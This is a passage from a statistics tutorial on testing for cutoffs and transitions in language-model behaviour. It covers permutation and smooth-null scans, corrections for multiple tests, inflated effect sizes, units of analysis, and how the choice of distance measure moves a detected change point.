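The shuffled data sets go through the same search as the real one, so the p-value accounts for the search, including the overlap between neighbouring cutoffs. Ratnasingam tested his procedure on simulated data with no change, using 20 to 200 observations from three different distributions. At the 5 percent level, it raised a false alarm between 3.4 and 6.1 percent of the time. *BOSS* (2023), a paper on choosing cutoffs for medical markers, cites a comparison by Hilsenbeck and Clark in which permutation came closer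 to the results from an independent sample than two formula-based corrections did.

Observations from the same unit have to be shuffled together. If the 200 observations are ten turns from each of 20 conversations, shuffling the turns separately would make the p-value too small, because turns within a conversation resemble each other. Searching again on each side of a detected break can also produce too many false alarms, so Ratnasingam suggests dividing the significance level by the maximum number of segments to be tested.

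His null hypothesis is that all observations come from the same distribution, so a small p-value means only that something changes with drift.

### Scanning against a smooth curve

To test for a transition, the analyst has to simulate data in which failure rises smoothly. She can do this by combining Hansen's idea of repeating the search with a smooth null:

1. Choose the range of cutoffs and the type of smooth curve before looking at the results.
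2. Fit the smooth curve to the real data.
3. At every candidate cutoff, add a jump to the curve, fit it again, and calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic. The largest value is the scan statistic. To look for a kink, add a change of slope instead.
4. Simulate a new data set from the curve in step 2. Each conversation keeps its drift score, and the curve gives its chance of failure.
5. Fit a new smooth curve to the simulated data and repeat all of step 3.
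6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 999 times, and calculate the p-value as in the permutation test.

Refitting the curve in step 5 matters because the analyst also had to estimate the curve for the real data. The result still depends on her choice of smooth curve.

Changing the null makes a large difference even with the simple z statistic that compares failure rates above and below a cutoff. Suppose the largest z in the artificial example is again 4.33, at a drift of 0.5, and the fitted line is close to the true one. In about half of the simulated data sets, z at 0.5 alone will exceed 4.33. The largest z over all cutoffs will exceed it even more often, so the p-value is above 0.5. The same data gave p-values of 0.000015 before any correction and 0.0006 after correcting for the search. In practice, the likelihood-ratio statistic in step 3 is better because it measures the improvement over the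 smooth curve instead of the total difference between the groups.

In *A new approach to dealing with the analysis of cutpoints*, the medical statisticians Gregory and Burchill (2013) proposed a similar check. They simulated data to judge whether a biomarker's effect on survival was "really a threshold effect", which a cutoff would describe best. They then used more simulations to correct the significance level for the search, and adjusted the survival curves on either side of the cutoff. It is right to check for a threshold first, because a researcher who skips that step can end up with a well-corrected p-value for a threshold that doesn't exist. Their conference abstract doesn't report how often the check mistook a smooth effect for a threshold, which the tutor's owners would most need to know.

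### What change-point software returns

Change-point software searches a series of measurements for places where its level or distribution shifts. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026), the series came from a small language model trained on about 100 million words. Manna and colleagues tested snapshots of the model taken during training on 67 types of grammatical contrast, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each type. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They measured how improbable the two kinds of sentence were according to the model and looked for the snapshot at which a difference emerged.

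One of their methods, CUSUM, takes the average gap after each snapshot, subtracts the average gap before it, and selects the snapshot where the difference is largest in size:

$$\text{CUSUM}(t) = \left|\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{after } t} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{up to } t}\,\right|.$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gap over the snapshots either after t or up to and including t. Some value of t always gives the largest difference, so this method always returns a change point, even for a straight line or pure noise.

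This version of CUSUM also has a weakness that the z statistic doesn't. If the gap grows in a straight line over evenly spaced snapshots, the difference between the averages is the same wherever the series is split, just as the tutor's failure rates differed by 30 points at every cutoff. The choice of snapshot then depends only on noise. The difference is noisiest near the ends of the series, where one of the averages includes very few snapshots. Manna and colleagues left out a small fraction of snapshots at each end, but many of their change points are still very early or very late, such as step 350 or step 30,000 out of 30,800.

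Manna and colleagues also used the software package ruptures, which looks for changes in the whole distribution and can return no change point. Both CUSUM and ruptures gave a change point for every one of the 67 contrasts, but the two points were often far apart. For sentences that test which verbs can take an object in a causative sense, CUSUM put the change at step 30,000 and ruptures put it at step 8,200. For one type of question, CUSUM put it at step 350 and ruptures at step 9,750. Manna and colleagues describe the separation in another contrast as very weak, but the two methods still gave change points for it, at steps 28,000 and 9,750.

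They didn't test whether any individual change point was significant. They sorted the contrasts into three groups, by whether the model preferred the right sentences early and late in training, and tested whether the average CUSUM date differed between the groups. The averages differed, with a p-value of 0.0006. But this could happen even if every curve were smooth, because smooth curves can rise at different times. The groups and the dates also come from the same curves, so they aren't independent.

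Choosing CUSUM was a kind of search, since Manna and colleagues made it their main method partly because it distinguished the groups more clearly. The p-value for the difference between groups isn't adjusted for that choice. With ruptures, the average dates were almost the same in all three groups, between about 6,200 and 7,000 steps. The 67 contrasts also came from a single training run, and some are near duplicates. Seven of the eight that test agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "this book" and "these books", have the same CUSUM date.

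Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase ends around 5,000 to 7,000 steps. They have some separate evidence for this, since the weights in different layers began to diverge at about 4,000 to 6,000 steps. A smooth-null scan of each grammar curve would show whether the behaviour also changes abruptly.

Researchers can also calculate a p-value that accounts for how the software chose the cutoff. *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020) uses selective inference, which compares the observed change only with data in which the algorithm would have chosen the same point. In simulations without a change, the selective p-values for the detected points were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, while ordinary p-values were not. This method corrects for the search, but like the permutation scan, it needs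 a null model in which the metric changes smoothly before it can support a claim of a transition.

### Counting the other searches

Researchers often search over more than the cutoff. Suppose an analyst tests three drift measures, 32 layers of the model, four window sizes (the number of turns over which she averages drift) and five models. That makes 1,920 combinations, each with its own search for a cutoff. Even if she corrects each search properly and tests at the 5 percent level, she should still expect about 96 false positives when there are no real transitions.

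Two common procedures correct a list of p-values. Holm's procedure controls the chance of any false positive. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and declares results significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the results it declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k results significant.

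Suppose five drift measures have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30:

| p-value | Holm's limit | Significant under Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

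Holm is the better choice for a company that wants to announce a particular cutoff, since a single false positive could mislead its customers. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a researcher screening many grammar curves for a few to study further, who can tolerate some false leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation between tests, while Holm's holds for any correlation.

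Either procedure should start from p-values that already allow for the search over cutoffs. The cancer database in *PrognoScan* (Mizuno, Kitada and colleagues, 2009) shows why it is necessary to correct for both the search and the number of tests. It applies the minimum-p method to the activity of any gene in more than 40 sets of patient data and corrects each p-value with the formula above. For the gene SIX1, 5 of 28 breast cancer tests were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. With Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg, only two remain significant, with p-values of 0.0002 and 0.0006, and both come from the same group of patients in Uppsala. The evidence for SIX1 is still good in that group, but the five original results should not be counted as separate confirmations.

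If the analyst only wants to test for an association, she can build all her searches into the permutation test. For each shuffle of the outcomes, she tries every measure, window and cutoff and records the largest statistic. This also accounts for the similarity between measures. Combining the searches is harder with a smooth null, because a curve that is smooth in one drift score may be steep in another. She can instead run a separate smooth-null scan for each measure and apply the Holm correction to the results.

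Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed a field in which researchers had rarely made such corrections. They found 15 studies that used texture features, numerical descriptions of the patterns in PET and CT scans, to predict cancer patients' outcomes. On average, each study had 44 patients and tested 38 hypotheses. From the number of hypotheses alone, Chalkidou and colleagues estimated an average false-positive probability of 76 percent, ranging from 34 to 99 percent.

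This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It treats the tests as independent, which makes it too high because many texture features are strongly correlated. It also ignores the search for the best cutoff, which makes it too low for the eight studies that searched without correcting for it. When Chalkidou and colleagues corrected the smallest published p-values for both problems, none of the nine studies they could check still had a significant result.

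They also replaced the texture features with 100 columns of random numbers and tried to predict the survival of 21 patients from a published study. Ten of the 100 columns were "significant" predictors at their best cutoffs. This 10 percent rate is lower than Altman's 40 percent, perhaps because there are few ways to divide so small a sample. For one column, the p-value was 0.020 at the best cutoff but 0.178 when they split the patients at the mean.

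The published findings were about as inconsistent as we would expect if they were false positives. No two of the 15 studies identified the same feature and cutoff as important. More uniform scans were a good sign for patients with oesophageal cancer in one study and a bad sign for patients with colorectal cancer in another. Correcting for the search also depends on researchers reporting everything they tried, and Altman suspected that many users of the minimum-p method never mentioned their search.

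## What an effect size at the cutoff shows

A p-value doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour changes at the cutoff, even if it accounts for the whole search for that cutoff. Researchers usually report the size of the change as Cohen's d for the difference between the two sides. But d measures the total difference, and a smooth relation with no jump at the cutoff can produce all of it.

In the artificial example, 25 percent of conversations with drift below 0.5 fail, compared with 55 percent of those above. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.47, and d is 0.30/0.47 = 0.64. This is a medium effect by Cohen's rule of thumb, although the example has no transition. d stays between 0.62 and 0.64 for any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9.

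### Splitting a score and comparing the halves

The effect is much larger if the analyst compares the two sides on the same score that she used to separate them. Suppose drift scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and she splits them at the median. The average score in each half is σ√(2/π), or 0.798σ, away from the middle. The variance within each half is σ²(1 − 2/π), which makes the standard deviation 0.603σ. The effect size is therefore

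$$d = \frac{2\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi}} = \frac{1.596}{0.603} = 2.65.$$

Since σ cancels out, every normal variable gives a d of 2.65, including a column of random numbers. The tutor's drift scores are evenly spread rather than normally distributed, so the averages of the two halves are 0.5 apart and the standard deviation within each is 0.144. That gives a d of 3.46, more than four times Cohen's threshold for a large effect, and d would be the same if drift had nothing to do with failure.

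### Averages of many answers

Averaging answers also raises d, even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose answers to short and long prompts differ by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.4. If each data point is instead the mean of 25 independent answers, the standard deviation falls to 10/√25 = 2, and d rises to 2.0.

Brand, Bradley and colleagues found large increases of this kind when they simulated psychology experiments with more and more trials or test items. The increase was smaller when the trials were correlated, because correlated errors don't cancel out as well. If m answers have a correlation of r with each other, averaging changes d to

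$$d_m = d\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}}.$$

With 25 answers and a correlation of 0.3, a d of 0.4 becomes 0.70, and no number of answers can raise it above 0.73.

Averaging is a legitimate way to make a measurement more precise. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains that experimenters often need only a few participants because they observe each one many times. But the resulting d describes the averages. For a student who reads one answer from the tutor, the relevant figure is still 0.4.

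The tutorial also distinguishes two versions of d for experiments that measure the same participants twice. One divides the mean difference by the spread of the scores, and the other divides it by the spread of each participant's change. If the developer asks the same questions at two report lengths and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, the second version is 2.2 times the first, so a reader can't interpret d without knowing which version she used.

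Averaging causes a worse problem for cutoffs, because it can make d large even when the trend is slight. Suppose the analyst sorts the tutor's 200 conversations by drift, averages them in ten batches of 20, and compares the five low batches with the five high ones. The expected d rises from 0.64 to about 2.1. If she had so many conversations that chance no longer mattered, the ten points would lie exactly on the line and d would be about 3.2, whatever the slope. A failure rate that rises by one percentage point over the whole range would give the same d as one that rises by 60.

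A gap between the tested values can raise d further. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line with report length, and the developer tests lengths of 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 80,000, 85,000 and 90,000 tokens, with enough questions at each length to make random error negligible. The average lengths of the short and long groups differ by 70,000 tokens, and the standard deviation within each group is 5,000, so d is 14. For comparison, one published context-length cutoff has a d of 8.2.

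### Keeping the largest difference

Searching for the best cutoff exaggerates the effect as well as its significance. In the artificial example, the true difference is 30 points at every cutoff, so the cutoff with the largest observed difference is the one where chance added the most. Even if drift and failure were unrelated, the best cutoff in a search over the middle 80 percent of the 200 conversations would show a difference of 14 points or more about half the time.

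*Inference After Estimation of Breaks* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2020) explains this bias with an investor who compares two strategies and picks the one whose average past return is larger in size, whether a gain or a loss. Luck probably contributed to the size of that return, so the return tends to overstate the size of the strategy's future gains or losses.

They measured the consequences for cutoffs in simulations based on a study of American neighbourhoods, which looked for a tipping point, a minority share of the population beyond which white residents leave in large numbers. In simulations with no tipping point, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the size of the jump contained the true value only 75 percent of the time with data modelled on Chicago, and 61.5 percent with data modelled on Los Angeles. With one large jump, the interval contained it about 95 percent of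 the time, because the search nearly always found the jump's true location. The usual interval is therefore least reliable when there is serious doubt that a cutoff exists.

Andrews and colleagues derive corrected intervals that contained the true value about 95 percent of the time in all their simulations. These intervals remain valid if the true relation is smooth, but if the statistical model includes no smooth trend, they describe the total difference between the two sides of the cutoff, not a jump at the cutoff.

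Selective publication adds to the exaggeration. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* simulated studies of an illusion in which a speaker's lip movements change what people hear. The two populations truly differed by 5 percentage points, but among studies with ten people from each, those that reached p < 0.05 found an average difference of over 35 points. Searching for a cutoff and then publishing only if the result is significant combines both sources of exaggeration.

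Exaggerated effects are also hard to combine. Altman discusses a review of 11 studies that linked the protein cathepsin D to the return of breast cancer. The studies used cutoffs from 24 to 78 picomoles per milligram, and their estimates of the added risk varied widely. He suspects that the minimum-p method caused some of this variation.

### The height of the jump

The effect size that bears on a transition is the height of the jump beyond what the smooth trend predicts, which is β in the models with a trend. For a kink, it is the change in slope. Percentage points are a better unit than standard deviations here, because averaging the answers doesn't change them. The artificial example gives very different results depending on what the analyst estimates:

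| Quantity, with 200 conversations and a cutoff of 0.5 fixed in advance | Expected value | Typical 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in failure rate between the two sides | 30 points | 17 to 43 |
| Cohen's d for the two sides | 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Jump beyond a straight line | 0 points | −26 to 26 |
| Change in slope, per 0.1 of drift | 0 points | −9 to 9 |

The first two intervals exclude zero, but neither measures a transition. The last two are centred on the correct value but are very wide. The slope is only 6 points per 0.1 of drift, so these data couldn't rule out that it more than doubles at 0.5.

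To interpret such an interval, the company has to decide beforehand what size of jump would be too small to matter. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, discusses a similar idea, the variance budget, or the amount of variation an application can tolerate. One proposal for financial figures is 5 percent either way. Suppose the company would not change its restart policy for a jump of less than 10 points. An interval entirely above 10 would then show a jump that matters, and one entirely between −10 and 10 would show that any jump is too small to matter. An interval from −26 to 26 leaves the question open. If the curve is really a straight line, the company would need about 3,800 conversations for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a jump of 10 points.

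Analysts often don't know whether to look for a jump or a kink. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2017) gives a method that estimates the change and its location without assuming either shape. The method is useful once a comparison with a smooth curve has given good evidence of a break.

### What a pass mark costs

Turning a continuous score into two categories discards information. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops tests to detect whether a cheaper version of a model has become less accurate. In a simulation of continuous scores with a small real decline, a test on the full scores gave a p-value of 0.007. When the test used only which version did better on each item, the p-value rose to 0.073, and the decline was no longer significant.

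This was one comparison on artificial data, but they got similar results with real answers. They tested two compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a correct one. With the full scores, the p-values for a decline were 0.00001 and 0.0014. When they converted each score to a pass or fail using a cutoff of 0.5, the p-values rose to 0.042 and 0.047.

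Splitting the control variable also discards information. If failure rises linearly with drift and drift scores are spread evenly, a split in the middle keeps three quarters of the information about how the two are related. The analyst would need about 267 conversations labelled "high" or "low" drift to learn as much as she could from 200 with actual scores.

### What counts as one observation

All these intervals depend on the number of independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends using the level at which experimental conditions are independently redrawn as the unit of analysis. Treating repeated measurements within a unit as independent is called pseudoreplication. In the extreme case described by Kübler and colleagues, a model always gives the same answers, so rerunning a benchmark adds no information, but a test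 that counts every repeat as new data can produce an arbitrarily small p-value.

The design effect measures how much the repetition matters. For units with m observations each and a correlation of r between observations from the same unit,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

If a researcher collects 100 responses from each of 10 models, and responses from the same model have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 1,000 responses then provide as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the standard error of the average is 5.5 times what it would be for 1,000 independent responses. Collecting ten times as many responses per model would leave the effective sample size at about 33, while spreading the original 1,000 responses evenly over 20 models would raise it to about 64.

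*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this ceiling in practice. Models rated each item in a benchmark ten times, and the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The right unit depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh responses to one prompt may be independent draws from a single model's output, but are not like responses from different people. For a claim about its own tutor, the company can treat separate conversations as units if they start from different requests. For a claim about chatbots in general, the unit is the model, and even different models share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information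 as two independent judges.

Shared prompts create the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, about 45 questions came from each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. None of the differences between the closest pairs of leading models was significant when the rule was the unit of analysis.

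Correcting for dependence between responses doesn't always overturn a result. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, and treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. They held about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals were 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between model generations were still highly significant when tested with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

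Researchers can also overstate the uncertainty. If the developer asks the same questions about short and long reports, some questions will be hard at both lengths, and that difficulty cancels out when she compares the results for each question at the two lengths. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring such pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison between a model and its compressed version.

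Readers can't always convert a published figure from one unit, such as prompts, to another, such as responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the chance that a single response is harmful.

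### Repeated runs and cloned agents

Repeated runs of the same prompt can give different answers, but the runs are not independent. Nicholson gave two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token. She divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs and got 0.24 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, or about seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. Replacing a few words of the prompt with synonyms at temperature 0 raised the ratios to 0.57 and 0.27.

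These figures count any change of wording, even a harmless one. Kübler and colleagues measured changes in correctness. They ran the same model twice on 25,282 benchmark items, and 1.31 percent of the scores flipped between right and wrong, including 6.56 percent of those on the maths problems. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points because the flips almost cancelled out. A drift score above zero may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs, and even real changes in individual answers can leave the failure rate unchanged.

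Running each item many times doesn't create new items either. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, presented 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so *GYROval* used the scenario as the unit of analysis.

Agents that talk to each other raise a further difficulty. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of one model in each simulation. The copies differed only in a private briefing that favoured one of two approaches to dividing a budget. In some simulations they discussed the budget for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't interact. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the simulation. Zheng and colleagues added up each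 agent's changes in five personality traits, averaged these totals across the agents in each simulation, and treated each simulation as one observation.

Interaction increased this drift by 0.917 in a scenario about community grants and by 0.912 in one about retraining workers, or about 0.18 points per trait. With eight interacting simulations and five others, there are 1,287 ways to assign the labels. In the first scenario, all eight interacting simulations drifted more than any of the other five, so the p-value was the smallest possible, 1/1,287 or 0.0008. In the second, it was 0.0039. Zheng and colleagues also tested other models with three simulations in each group, where a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10 however large the effect.

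The reported effect sizes illustrate the problem with averages. They are about 1.0 for both scenarios, apparently relative to the spread among individual agents. Judging by the confidence interval for the first scenario, its effect size would be about 3 relative to the spread among simulation averages.

The evidence that interaction makes agents resemble each other is weaker than the evidence that they change. The correlation between agents in the same simulation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. The highest value implies a design effect of 1.91, so eight agents would provide about as much information as four independent ones. Agents that spent the same number of steps writing privately also drifted much more than agents that neither interacted nor wrote. The remaining difference between social and solitary agents was about 0.2 and not significant. Still, agents that share a conversation can influence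 each other, which is enough reason to treat the whole simulation as the unit of analysis.

### Fifteen documents and a p-value below 10⁻²⁷

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) reports a d above 1.88 and p-values below 10⁻²⁷ for the claim that a description of an AI agent's identity puts a model into a characteristic internal state. The experiment used a long description of an agent called YAR, seven rewritten versions of it, and seven descriptions of other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. Vasilenko fed each document to Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the model's internal activity over all tokens, and calculated cosine distances between documents.

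These figures come from fifteen documents. The eight YAR versions form 28 pairs with each other and 56 pairs with the other agents' descriptions. The main test treats these 84 distances as independent, but they aren't, because each YAR version appears in 14 of them. If one version is unusual, all 14 distances change together.

A permutation test on the documents would avoid this problem. There are 6,435 ways to choose which eight of the 15 documents count as YAR, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6,435, or about 0.00016. Even Vasilenko's permutation p-values, which are below 0.0001, are smaller than that. Repeating the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, but it used the same 15 documents.

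Vasilenko reports a d of about 1.9, but the standard formula gives 4.1 to 4.4 from the published averages and standard deviations. The lower figure apparently comes from dividing by the spread of all 84 distances, which includes the difference between the groups. With groups of 28 and 56, d calculated this way can't exceed about 2.1, however far apart the groups are.

The separation is clear, since at two of the three layers of Llama every distance between YAR versions was smaller than every distance to another agent. But the eight versions are rewordings of one text, so YAR is a single case for any claim about identity descriptions in general. Vasilenko also rewrote the description of a financial analyst called Sigma seven times, and those versions clustered too. He concludes that a model represents paraphrases of any coherent document similarly. YAR's versions were still closer together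 than Sigma's, with a d of 0.46 to 0.88, but this compares only two agents, and YAR's description is about four times as long as Sigma's.

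## How the choice of distance moves the cutoff

Every drift score depends on a formula for the distance between two answers, or between two sets of answers. Changing the formula can move a cutoff, blur it or make it disappear, even though the conversations stay the same.

### Distances between answers and between distributions

For two embedding vectors a and b, the cosine and Euclidean distances are

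$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad d_E = \|a - b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2},$$

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine distance depends only on direction and runs from 0 to 2. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, so it also depends on length. If b points the same way as a but is twice as long, the cosine distance is 0 and the Euclidean distance is the length of a.

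A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a researcher may want to compare how likely each answer is in two settings. If these probabilities are p(x) and q(x), and m is their average, three common measures are total variation (TV), Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|, \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

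$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

TV is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence usually changes when p and q swap places, and it is infinite if an answer has nonzero probability under p but zero under q. JS divergence is symmetric and always finite. Its square root also behaves like an ordinary distance, in that a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route (*Naturalness and Fisher Information*, 2026).

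JS divergence can't exceed the logarithm of 2, a limit that *Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses to keep its scores stable. The limit is 0.693 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives the same divergence as 0.27 with natural logarithms and 0.39 with base 2, so a cutoff of 0.3 on JS divergence is ambiguous unless the researcher states the base.

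The measures can also disagree about which change is larger. Suppose the tutor's replies are hints, questions or full solutions:

| Replies at the start | Replies later | TV | KL(later ‖ start) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hints, 10% solutions | 50% hints, 50% solutions | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 60% hints, 40% questions | 60% hints, 40% solutions | 0.40 | infinite | 0.28 |

TV is the same for both changes, but JS divergence is nearly three times as large for the second, in which the tutor starts giving solutions it never gave before. JS divergence therefore can't be calculated from TV alone.

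### What a change of measure preserves

Some measures are only different scales for the same quantity. Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, and then

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_E = \sqrt{2\,d_{\cos}}.$$

A cutoff of 0.80 on cosine distance becomes 1.26 on Euclidean distance, and exactly the same answers lie above it.

When one measure is a continuous, strictly increasing function of another, the answers keep their order and every cutoff on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other. A jump stays a jump, because different levels on one scale are still different on the other, and a continuous function can't add a jump to a curve that had none. But the function can stretch one part of the scale and compress another, which changes how steep the curve is and where it bends.

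Suppose the embedding of the tutor's answers turns 10 degrees further from its original direction with every message. Cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle from the original direction, and it rises fastest around 90 degrees, at the ninth message. Euclidean distance is 2 sin(θ/2), which rises fastest at the first message and then slows. An analyst who places the cutoff at the steepest point will therefore get very different cutoffs from the two distances, even though the embedding turns at a constant rate.

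The conversion between cosine and Euclidean distance fails for averages. Suppose two answers in one conversation both have a cosine distance of 0.5, and two in another have cosine distances of 0.1 and 0.9. Both conversations average 0.5. The Euclidean distances are 1.00 for both answers in the first conversation and 0.45 and 1.34 in the second, so the averages are 1.00 and 0.89. If the 0.9 distance were 1.0 instead, the second conversation would have a larger average cosine distance than the first (0.55 against 0.50) but a smaller average Euclidean distance (0.93 against 1.00).

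This can make a jump appear in one plot but not in another. Suppose every answer to a short prompt has a cosine distance of 0.5 from the reference, but beyond a certain prompt length half the answers are at 0.1 and half at 0.9. The average cosine distance stays flat, while the average Euclidean distance drops from 1.00 to 0.89. The answers have become bimodal, which is a real change in behaviour, but an analyst who plots only average cosine distance will miss it. With an odd number of answers, the median cosine distance converts exactly to the median Euclidean distance, because both distances rank the answers in the same order.

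### Searching for the fastest change

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, turned these distances into a general search for transitions. They adapted it from physics, where researchers often don't know in advance which property of a material will change. The method compares the whole distribution of texts that a model produces, so nobody has to design a score for each task:

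1. Choose evenly spaced values of the control variable T.
2. At each value, have the model generate thousands of short texts, and record how probable each text is at this and nearby values.
3. Pick a candidate T* halfway between two neighbouring values. Average the text distributions at the L values just below it, and do the same for the L values just above it.
4. Calculate the distance between these two averages:

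$$D(T^*) = D\left[P_{\text{left}},\, P_{\text{right}}\right], \qquad P_{\text{left}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{T \in \text{left}} P(x \mid T),$$

and likewise for the right side.

5. Repeat this for every candidate, and treat the local maxima of D as transitions.

The segment length L sets the scale on which the method detects changes. For the distance, Arnold and colleagues used TV, JS divergence and a measure they call linear dissimilarity, which is half the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over all texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. They relied mostly on linear dissimilarity, as a compromise between sensitivity and numerical stability.

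When L is 1 and the step δ between neighbouring values is small, JS divergence depends only on the step and on the Fisher information F, which measures how fast the distribution is changing:

$$F(T) = \sum_x \frac{1}{P(x \mid T)}\left(\frac{\partial P(x \mid T)}{\partial T}\right)^2, \qquad \text{JS} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,F(T)\,\delta^2.$$

Linear dissimilarity has the same kind of limit. Arnold and colleagues state it for a family of distances that includes TV, but their proof requires a smooth function, and the function that defines TV has a corner. The earlier paper *Machine learning phase transitions* (Arnold, Lörch and colleagues, 2023) showed that TV instead shrinks in proportion to the step δ, so halving the step halves TV but divides JS divergence by four.

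TV and JS divergence can disagree even when the failure rate rises in a straight line. In the artificial example, the tutor's failure rate p rises linearly with drift, so TV between neighbouring drift scores is constant and has no peak. JS divergence between neighbouring scores depends on the Fisher information, 0.36/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a drift of 0, 1.44 at 0.67 and 1.71 at 1. By JS divergence, the tutor therefore changes fastest at the beginning, because going from 10 to 11 percent failures is a bigger relative change than going from 50 to 51.

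Two distance measures can agree on a cutoff even when the behaviour doesn't jump there. If failures follow a smooth logistic curve that rises from 27 percent at a drift of 0.4 to 73 percent at 0.6, total variation distance (TV) and Jensen-Shannon divergence both peak at 0.5. Arnold and colleagues define a transition as a rapid change in the distribution, which includes curves like this one. A researcher can look for a jump by making the grid finer. On a smooth curve, the distance between neighbouring grid points shrinks towards zero as the spacing does. If the failure rate jumps from 10 to 60 percent, TV across the jump stays at 0.5 however fine the grid is.

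### A peak that every measure finds

Arnold and colleagues first tried a prompt with a known answer: "T is larger than 42. True or False?", where T is a whole number. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, generated 10,280 ten-token answers for each value of T. With L = 3, all the measures peaked around 42. Base models, which have had no chat training, showed no peak, so the method does not always produce one.

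The peaks had different widths, narrowest for JS divergence and widest for TV. The measures themselves can produce this difference. Suppose a model always answers "False" up to 42 and always "True" above it. With L = 3, the distances near the jump would be:

| Grid steps between T* and the jump | TV | Linear dissimilarity | JS, divided by ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
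| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This imaginary model changes in a single step, yet all three peaks are several steps wide, and their widths rank in the same order that Arnold and colleagues observed. A wide peak is therefore weak evidence of a gradual change. The researcher has to compare it with the peak that a perfect jump would give for the same measure and L.

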